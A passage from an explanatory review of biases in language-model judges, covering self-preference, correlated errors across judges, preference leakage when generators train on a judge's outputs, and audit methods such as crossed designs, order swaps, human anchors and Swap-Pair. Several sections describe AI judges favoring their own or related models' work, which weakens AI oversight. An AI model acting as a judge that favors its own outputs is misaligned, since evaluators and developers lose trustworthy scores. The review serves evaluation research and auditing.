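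On ordinary short stories, however, one language model judge favored machine-written work more than people did. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five models. People and the judge rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. On novelty, people rated the machine stories 0.15 points higher than the human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the judge rated them 0.70 higher. On fluency, people rated the machine stories 0.19 higher and the judge rated them 0.57 higher.

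The judge's preference is harder to measure on overall creativity, because the judge gave every machine story a 5 and the human stories an average of 4.90. The 0.10 difference is statistically significant because the scores hardly vary, but it is no larger than the difference in people's scores, which favored the machine stories by 0.11.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5.5, when reviewing scientific papers, scored those written by DeepSeek models higher than human-written ones on the same topics. Human annotators who compared 15 pairs did not share this preference. However, the researchers had picked the pairs with the largest score gaps, where GPT-5.5 is most likely to have made a mistake, so people would probably disagree with it less on ordinary pairs.

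Weak papers can create the appearance of favoritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts had substantial help from a language model. At one conference, reviewers who used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference disappeared when the researchers took the papers' quality into account.

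For example, suppose reviewers who use a model add one point to weak papers and nothing to strong ones. If 25% of human-written papers and 60% of model-assisted papers are weak, human-written papers gain 0.25 points on average and model-assisted papers gain 0.60. The gap comes from leniency toward weak papers, whoever wrote them. Since people wrote or edited many of these reviews, the study is only indirect evidence about models judging alone, but differences in quality could distort any comparison that doesn't control for them.

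### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies often differ from human opinion in the same direction. *DSArena* (2026) compared people with three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, on 500 pairs of data analyses by AI agents. Each judge agreed with people on 66% to 67% of pairs. Compared with people, the judges leaned toward analyses with more tool calls and generated files, and away from faster ones with more visual reports. People chose the faster analysis 37.4% of the time, compared with an average of 31.1% for the judges.

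On questions with known answers, models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

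Some of this agreement would occur even if the models had nothing in common, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and an answer key can contain errors. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

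Shared mistakes inflate the scores of weaker models. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the candidate on 60%, as follows:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 55% | 25% |
| Judge wrong | 5% | 15% |

The judge marks the candidate correct when their answers match. They match on the 55% of questions that both get right. If they also give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, that adds 9 points, for a score of 64%. If their wrong answers were random, these matches would add only 5 points, and the candidate would get its true score of 60%. The judge underrates a candidate much stronger than itself, because it marks the candidate wrong whenever the candidate correctly disagrees. Kim and colleagues found both patterns, and scores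 were most inflated for models related to the judge.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. Their measure is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, based on the probabilities they give each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If both accuracies are 80% on four-option questions, two unrelated models would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If the models being compared actually agree 75% of the time, $\kappa_p$ is 0.28.

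Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Judges' scores for the models correlated strongly with the models' similarity to the judge (0.84 on average). Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models resemble accurate judges by giving the same right answers. After the researchers controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, so similarity accounted for roughly 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores. The study did not change any model's similarity to see whether its scores changed, so it does not prove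 that similarity causes higher scores. It also tested judgments of correctness, and judges may not show the same preference for prose that resembles their own.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much independent information a panel of nine judges from seven model families provides. The judges' main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

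To count the effective votes, record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, and calculate the correlation between every two judges' records. Let $\bar\phi$ be the average of these correlations and $k$ the number of judges. If each judge's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the panel's average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\bar\phi\bigr).$$

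With $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, a hundred judges would be worth 2.52, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.440 and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

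Some of the correlation comes from hard items, which anyone might get wrong. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the correlation. Panels of ten people, simulated from the annotators' answers, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three datasets.

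Using models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly, from an average of about 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

### What agreement is worth

A unanimous verdict from all nine judges is weaker evidence than nine independent votes would be. Suppose each judge picks the better of two texts 70% of the time, and we have no other evidence about which is better. If the judges' errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right would be (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1. Treating the panel as 2.18 independent votes gives about 6 to 1. This is only a rough use of the formula, but the result is much closer to Kohli's data, in which unanimous verdicts on the main task were right 90.9% of the time, or 10 to 1.

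If all the judges share a preference, their agreement can be even less informative, and the number of effective votes may not show this. The formula describes how errors vary from item to item, but a shared preference can also shift every judge's average. Suppose nine judges each choose the machine-written text 95% of the time when it is better and 85% of the time when it is worse. Even if their votes were otherwise independent, a unanimous vote for the machine text would raise even odds that it is better to only (0.95/0.85)⁹, or about 2.7 to 1. A single vote for the human text would be stronger evidence, giving odds of 0.15/0.05, or 3 to 1, that the human text is better.

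Models may also agree because the machine-written text is better. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right 90.9% of the time when it was unanimous but only 63.1% of the time when it was divided, so agreement is some evidence that the panel is right. Human readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer scientific passages that a language model had revised, especially for how clear and exciting they were, though they preferred many of the originals.

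Data from Laurito and colleagues suggest that better writing explains at most part of models' preference for machine-written work. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, and people chose them 61% of the time. If people's choices are a fair guide to quality, better writing explains 11 of the 28 points by which the models' figure exceeds an even split, but not the other 17. It would explain none of the models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which people chose only 36% of the time.

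## How does a generator's style come to count as quality?

A judge usually isn't told who wrote a candidate, so any favor toward its own model or a related one has to come from something in the text. One explanation is that judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, and their own text is especially easy for them to predict. Another is that a judge recognizes its own text and favors it for that reason. A third is that a generator trained on text from the judge or a related model may have picked up the habits that the judge rewards.

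These explanations lead to different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should favor predictable text whoever wrote it, and should not prefer its own text to equally predictable text from other models. If recognition is the cause, scores should depend on who the judge identifies as the author, even when it is wrong. If shared training data is the cause, a judge should favor a model trained on its output even when another company built that model. More than one explanation can be true, since training on a judge's output also makes a model's text more familiar to that judge.

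### Text that is easy to predict

The familiarity explanation comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had eight models judge pairs of chatbot responses that people had already compared. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the other response, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The 52-point difference probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs, so some of their preferences for the other response may be mistakes. A fair judge would have preferred GPT-4's response in those cases.

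The researchers then measured the perplexity of each response for the six judges they could test. Four of the six favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and this preference was about as strong whether or not the judge had written the response. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI's models did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

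Awuni and colleagues provide newer evidence from their four families of open models. They recorded the log-likelihood that each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The average per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family, or a probability of about 50% for a typical token, and −1.38 for the others, or about 25%.

They then estimated how much it helped a response to come from the judge's model family, controlling for quality, style and length. The estimate was 0.299 on a log-odds scale, or about 35% higher odds of winning. When they also controlled for the difference in the probabilities the judge assigned to the two responses, the estimate fell by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds, but was still statistically significant.

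This result doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose a developer tunes two models to answer in numbered steps. Both models will write numbered steps, assign them high probability, and perhaps favor them as judges. Controlling for likelihood would then remove much of the estimated family preference, even if likelihood had no influence on the verdicts. Text that is more predictable to a judge may also be better in ways the controls missed. Estimates on a log-odds scale can also change when researchers add any variable that predicts the verdict. Awuni and colleagues make these points and propose a more direct test, which would change how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

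To compare outputs of similar perplexity, Pombal and colleagues divided the outputs of all 12 generators into four equal groups by perplexity for each of nine open judges. Within each group, they compared how often judges wrongly passed their own failed outputs with how often they wrongly passed those of unrelated models. In the lowest-perplexity group, the ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.48 for code (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for simple instructions. If familiarity were the whole explanation, all three ratios should be close to 1.

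The result for code therefore suggests that something else is involved, but the comparison is rough. The group spans a quarter of all outputs, so a judge's own outputs may still have the lowest perplexity within it. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

Perplexity also doesn't fully explain the preference for English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that, for the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

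Chae and colleagues use an experiment with story elements to argue against familiarity as the explanation. Each of the ten models made characteristic choices, and a simple classifier matched selections to the right model 50.7% of the time. If judges favored what was familiar, they should have preferred their own selections, but the researchers found no clear sign of this after their controls. This is weak evidence about perplexity because the selections were prewritten sentences in random order, and a judge may not find such a list easier to predict just because it would have chosen the same items.

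### Recognizing its own work

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own writing because they recognize it, based on experiments with news summaries. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by two other models and by people 73.5% of the time. The researchers then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

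But the training may have raised the recognition and preference scores directly. A model that has just learned to pick its own summary when asked who wrote it might keep picking it when asked which is better. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same trend, which makes this explanation less likely. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

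Later studies cast doubt on how well models recognize their own writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Llama 3 could often distinguish its text from that of other chat models, but lost most or all of this ability when the researchers made the texts equal in length. It could still tell its own text from human writing.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models to pick the author of each of 2,000 texts from a list. The same ten models had written the texts. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts, and only four of the ten models ever named themselves. In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out, stating that GPT-5 had not been released.

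The models' explanations often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. A model may therefore guess that it wrote a text because it thinks the text is good, which complicates the link between recognition and preference.

Recognition could explain a result from Pombal and colleagues, who asked the nine open judges whether they had written each output, then split the judges' own outputs by the answer. When judges claimed their code as their own, they wrongly passed its failures 1.88 times as often as those of unrelated models. When they did not claim it, the ratio was 0.72. But the same gap would appear if judges claimed the programs that looked correct to them and disowned the ones that looked faulty. The gap was much smaller for medical answers (1.01 and 0.78) and simple instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

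### False labels

One way to separate the two possibilities is to tell the judge who made each selection, as Chae and colleagues did in a second experiment with story elements. For each of ten judges, they formed 40 pairs, each matching one of the judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection three times labeled as its own and three times labeled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

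Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the label called it their own. Who had really made the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores with the self-label, but they differed in how their scores compared with those they gave without labels:

| Judge | Change with self-label | Change with other-label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
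| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The experiment shows that labeling who wrote a text can change a judge's verdict. But part of the effect may be unrelated to the judge's identity, because only the other-label contains the words "language model", and Haverals and Martin found that models mark down writing labeled as machine-made.

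The direction of a label's effect also depends on what the judge is scoring. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, labels naming the models slightly reduced self-preference.

In practice, most judges see no label, so they would have to infer the author from the text. The label experiments show what could happen if judges made that inference, but they don't establish that judges make it.

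### Changing the style of an answer

If something in the wording leads a judge to favor its own answer, changing the wording should weaken the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short explanation. They took pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the competing answer was right, and had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

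The table shows how often four judges chose the right answer in these pairs, and how often they recognized their own answers across a wider set. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Chose the right answer: before | After | Recognized its own answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
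| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

A two-word edit improved every judge's accuracy by three to seven points, probably not by making the answers worse. People who compared 500 answers before and after the edit saw no difference in quality, and the same kind of edit affected judges less when neither answer was their own.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the change to weaker recognition. Across their main experiments, judges did tend to favor the wrong answers they recognized as their own (a correlation of 0.63). But Mistral hardly ever recognized its own answers even before the edit, and its verdicts changed the most. Familiarity could explain the results equally well. A model tends to choose words it finds likely, so replacing them with synonyms usually makes its own text less predictable to it, with a smaller effect on other models' text.

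Most of the preference remained after the edit. Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time, perhaps because they still judged it correct.

A stronger edit had the opposite effect and increased self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the main cause, self-preference should have fallen. The researchers conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. The paraphrasing may also have weakened the rival's argument, which the human quality check would not have caught because it covered only the synonym edits.

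To test whether style could outweigh a judge's own choice of answer, they also had the judge write an explanation for its rival's option and the rival write one for the judge's option. When the explanation for the rival's correct option was their own, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose that option, while the two weaker judges became less likely. For the stronger judges, an explanation in their own words could therefore outweigh their original choice.

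Style also mattered for code. The researchers took faulty programs written by two Llama models that also served as judges, had another model rewrite them in a different style, and checked that their test outputs stayed the same. After the rewrite, Llama 3.3 70B correctly chose GPT-4o's program over its own 50% of the time, up from 39%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy against GPT-4o did not change. Accuracy did not fall in any of the other comparisons, though some appear to involve very few programs.

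Chen, Wang and colleagues also conclude that response style and the judge's post-training data affect self-preference. A generator can also acquire a judge's style from training data.

### Models trained on the judge's writing

Many developers train new models on text written by stronger ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favors models trained on its own writing. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers used each set of responses to train two student models, one from Mistral-7B and one from Qwen2.5-14B. They used the base versions so that earlier instruction tuning would not affect the results. The teachers then judged the students against one another.

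Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$, and let $A_i$ be that student's average win rate from the two teachers being compared. The preference leakage score for teachers 1 and 2 is

$$L=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{11}-A_1}{A_1}+\frac{W_{22}-A_2}{A_2}\right).$$

For example, GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's student 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% of the time when Gemini was. These average 45.95%, so the student's win rate with GPT-4o as the judge was 19.9% above its average. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time when Gemini was the judge and 44.9% when GPT-4o was, so its win rate with Gemini as the judge was 16.9% above its average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

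This does not mean that each judge adds 18 points to its student's win rate. If there are no ties and the two judges' win rates for a student differ by $d$, the formula simplifies to

$$L=\frac{d}{4A_1(1-A_1)}.$$

For evenly matched students, $A_1$ is 0.5 and the score equals $d$, the gap between the two judges. Each judge is only half that far from the average of the two, or about nine points in the example. The same gap gives a higher score when the students are unevenly matched. The score would be 28.6% if one student won 20% of the time on average.

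The scores varied greatly between pairs of teachers. For the Mistral students, the average over two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students followed the same pattern, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. The near-zero scores do not prove that GPT-4o and Llama are neutral, since both may reward the same habits.

The researchers then varied the relationship between the judges and the models that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and judges from OpenAI and Google:

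| How the judge is related to the writer of the data | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's responses to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer learned from the judge's responses to other prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series of one family, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Different series of one family, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

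In the two cases of inherited data, a Mistral model was trained on the judge's responses and then generated the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge wrote none of the new model's training data, yet the leakage was almost as strong. Sharing a developer had much less effect than this indirect link through training data. The lowest figure may partly reflect weaker judging, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are older models, and a judge that often guesses will show little preference for any model.

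The judges did not seem able to recognize their own students' responses. When asked to pick their student's response from two, they were right 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet BERT, a much smaller language model, learned to identify with 82.4% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. The students' responses therefore contained clear traces of their teachers, which judges could reward without being able to identify the source. This is some of the best evidence that favoritism does not require explicit recognition.

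To find out which features of the responses mattered, Li, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite them before judging. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing distinctive style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing either style or formatting lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%, but changing the wording lowered it only to 18.2%. Surface form evidently accounts for part of the effect. But Qwen3-8B wrote all the rewritten responses, and this shared authorship may explain some of the reduction, regardless of what each rewrite was meant to remove.

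### When the judge also labels the training data

A judge can pass on its preferences without writing any of the training text. In another test, Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini choose the better of two existing responses, then trained the students on those choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the students were trained on the teachers' own text. When the students only saw four of a teacher's responses as examples in the prompt, the score was −2.7%.

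Training on a judge's choices can create a feedback loop. The judge labels the responses it prefers, the student learns to write more like them, and the judge then gives the student a higher score. If the developer treats that score as progress and uses the student to write the next set of responses, the judge's preferences become stronger in each round. The results for inherited data suggest that such preferences can persist when passed from one model to the next.

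Suppose a model writes half of its responses as lists and half as equally good paragraphs. When a judge compares a list with a paragraph, it chooses the list 60% of the time. The developer has the judge compare random pairs of the model's responses, trains the model to write lists as often as they appear among the winners, and repeats this. Lists make up 55% of the responses after one round, 60% after two and 74% after five.

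The change would be hard to detect from the judge's scores. If the same judge compared the final model's responses with the original's, it would prefer the final model's only about 52% of the time. A developer could easily mistake that for a small improvement in quality, even though the only change is how often the model writes lists.

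## How should a judge be audited and corrected before its scores are used?

An audit of a judge begins by recording the exact version, developer and base model of the judge and each generator, along with any other models that wrote or labeled their training data. The evaluator can then see which pairs of judge and generator carry the most risk of favoritism. The developer's name alone is a poor guide, since Li, Sun and colleagues found that training a generator on a judge's writing led to much more favoritism than a shared developer did.

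Developers publish only part of this history, so a link may exist even where none is known, as for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 in the study by Koyama and colleagues. The record also goes out of date. Yang and colleagues recommend checking judges for bias periodically, because a judge's behavior can change between versions.

### How many models to cross

The evaluator then needs a crossed design with several models from each developer. In the product, paper and film descriptions that Żatuchin reanalyzed, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, and one such pair is too few to measure a preference for text from other models by the judge's developer.

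Żatuchin also gives a formula for planning the size of such a study. Suppose $k$ models both write and judge, and each cell of the matrix is the share of $n$ choices that went to the model's text. This share varies partly by chance, with variance $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the typical share. It also varies because each judge responds to each writer in its own way. This cell noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and asking the same judge about more texts does not reduce it.

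The own-model premium is the difference between two averages, one over the $k$ own-model cells and one over the other $k(k-1)$. If $v$ is the total variance of one cell, the premium has variance $v/k+v/(k(k-1))$, which simplifies to $v/(k-1)$. Its standard error is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}.$$

With cell noise of 0.037, a typical share of 0.7 and 200 choices per cell, the numerator is 0.00137 + 0.00105 = 0.00242. The standard error is 0.025 with five models and 0.016 with ten. A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a premium when the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, which is 0.040 for five models and 0.027 for ten. If the true premium is 0.05, the test will detect it 66% of the time with five models and 92% of the time with ten.

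| Models | Choices per cell | Total choices | Chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

Eight models with 200 choices per cell give as small a standard error as five models with 3,000, and require about a sixth as many judgments. With five models, the standard error would still be 0.0185 even with unlimited choices.

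The 0.037 figure is an average over three quite different datasets. Cell noise was 0.059 for films, 0.026 for products and undetectable for paper abstracts. With noise of 0.059, the formula gives ten models only about a 72% chance of detecting the same premium. With no cell noise, more choices would help as much as the formula's second term allows. A small pilot can show which case applies.

### Both orders, and an anchor

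The evaluator should show each judge every pair in both orders and keep both verdicts, because averaging them can hide real preferences. If position decides 40% of a judge's pairs, a true family preference of 10 points appears as 6. In the 27 runs for which Żatuchin had the data, position decided a median of 40% of items (range 8% to 84%). Żatuchin recommends recording the position of each chosen text and including it in the statistical model, which keeps more information than discarding the affected pairs.

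To detect preferences that all the judges share, the evaluator also needs an independent reference, such as human ratings. Yang and colleagues estimate that human ratings for their 2,000 responses would have cost $5,000 to $7,500, with three people spending two to three minutes on each response at $25 an hour. They instead paid $77.81 to have GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the responses, but these models may have the same preferences as the judges under test. At the same rates, human ratings for a random 300 responses would cost about $750 to $1,125.

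A small anchor of human choices can detect only large biases. If people choose between the candidates in 400 pairs, the share of choices going to one side has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a 10-point gap between people and judges would be clear but a 3-point gap would not. People differ in taste, as judges do, so it is better to have many raters judge a few pairs each than a few raters judge many.

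With these data, the evaluator can estimate the two kinds of bias separately. Suppose people choose a model's text over a human's 50% of the time, unrelated judges choose it 60% of the time, and a judge from the same family chooses it 72% of the time. The bias shared by the judges is 10 points, and the same-family judge has a further bias of 12 points. Averaging all the judges before comparing them with people would mix the two biases. The estimates still depend on whose opinions the anchor represents, and they don't show what in the text causes either bias.

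### Changing one feature at a time

To find what is biasing a judge, an evaluator can change something that should not matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark for this purpose that covers 12 features, including length, formatting, citations, flattery, a confident tone, the order of the candidates, and claims about what most people prefer.

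The researchers started with pairs of responses that people had already compared. For features of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept those for which it still agreed with the human label. The benchmark's main measure looks only at pairs that a judge originally got right and gives the percentage that it gets wrong after the change. These are some of the results:

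| Judge | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Order | All 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 21.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 43.6 | 52.8 | 35.2 |

All five models in the table have newer successors, but the results still show that an overall score is not enough, because the first three judges have similar totals but quite different weaknesses. Accuracy is not enough either. Two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one changed 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 23.3%.

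The measure exaggerates the bias of strong judges because it ignores changes from wrong to right. Claude went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118, so its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. An audit should report both counts.

To test for gender and race bias, the researchers put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the better response and compared the judge's verdict with its verdict on the original. A judge might mark down any irrelevant opening sentence, so an evaluator should also try a neutral one.

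JudgeBiasBench can help explain a judge's preference for its own model family, but it does not measure that preference, because the same model rewrote both responses in the style tests. For example, if a family's responses are unusually long and its judge is especially sensitive to length, length may account for part of the preference.

An audit should report the uncertainty of all these estimates. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so Yang and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. Some of the judging is also worth repeating, because results can vary between runs. In the data Żatuchin used, a repeat run typically changed a cell by 1.2 percentage points, but one cell changed by 16 points. Testing many judges on many features will also produce false alarms. If 18 judges with no real biases were each tested on 12 features, about 11 of the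 216 tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

### When one more image changes the winner

Image judges need an extra check if they choose from a list. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found that adding an image the judge considers worse than both A and B can change its choice from A to B. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B chose the image that people had ranked first out of three. The researchers then added an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had given 1.1 out of 10 when scoring it alone, and the judge switched to another of the original three.

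To measure this, the researchers took sets of three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt and added a fourth, trying up to 50 different ones. Each added image had to lose to the top two in the judge's paired comparisons, in both orders. As a control, they added 50 nearly identical copies of one such image. The table shows the percentage of sets in which the winner depended on which image they added.

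| Judge | Different worse images | Copies of one worse image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 |

These figures count the sets in which at least one of many added images changed the result, so 40% is not the chance that a single bad image would change it. One worse image changed the winner about as often as one copy or a plain gray square did. But someone who could choose which image to add could try many to find one that helps a favorite. A leaderboard could also change its ranking of two generators just because a third, weaker one joined.

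Averaging over different orders of the list does not solve the problem. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it left a difference of 24.7 points. Chang and colleagues instead show the judge two images at a time, so that a third cannot affect the comparison. Their method, Swap-Pair, asks about each pair in both orders and adds up how strongly the judge favors each image. If the judge always gives the first image the same advantage, that advantage cancels out.

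Combining the pairs takes care because paired preferences can form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and A wins overall because its victory was the most decisive. Now add D, which beats A but loses to B and C. If we count wins, B and C have two each and A has only one, so A no longer wins. Swap-Pair avoids this by first removing any image that loses to a rival that also beats everything the image beats. D beats only A, and C beats both D and A, so Swap-Pair removes D and A still wins. With Swap-Pair, the differences in the table fell to 1.4 points or less.

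This requires many messages, 56 for the 28 pairs that eight images make. This table compares several methods using Qwen3-VL-8B. The last two columns show how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved, as scored by HPSv2.1 (an image reward model) and by people. The human ratings come from a separate test with nine images per prompt.

| Method | Messages for eight images | Winner changes with order | Improvement, HPSv2.1 | Improvement, people |
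|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 0% | 43.1% | 31.0% |
| One list | 1 | 62.5% | 47.5% | 27.6% |
| Average of eight list orders | 8 | 25.0% | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| Every pair in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0% | 64.2% | 38.0% |

Swap-Pair is the safest choice when a result matters or when the scores will train a generator. For routine selection, averaging eight list orders gives most of the benefit with a seventh of the messages. Neither method removes a preference for a family or a style, and such a preference can affect a comparison of two images as easily as a list.

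### Leaving out relatives and using a panel

The most direct correction for family preference is to keep judges from scoring models in their own family. This is easy if enough unrelated judges are available, but it can't remove bias that comes from unknown links between models. It can also make scores unfair, because different generators may get different judges. Suppose judges A, B and C give every output 6, 7 and 8 points. If each judge skips its own family, A's outputs average 7.5 and C's average 6.5, although all the outputs are equally good. Subtracting each judge's average score first prevents this, as does using the same unrelated judges for every generator.

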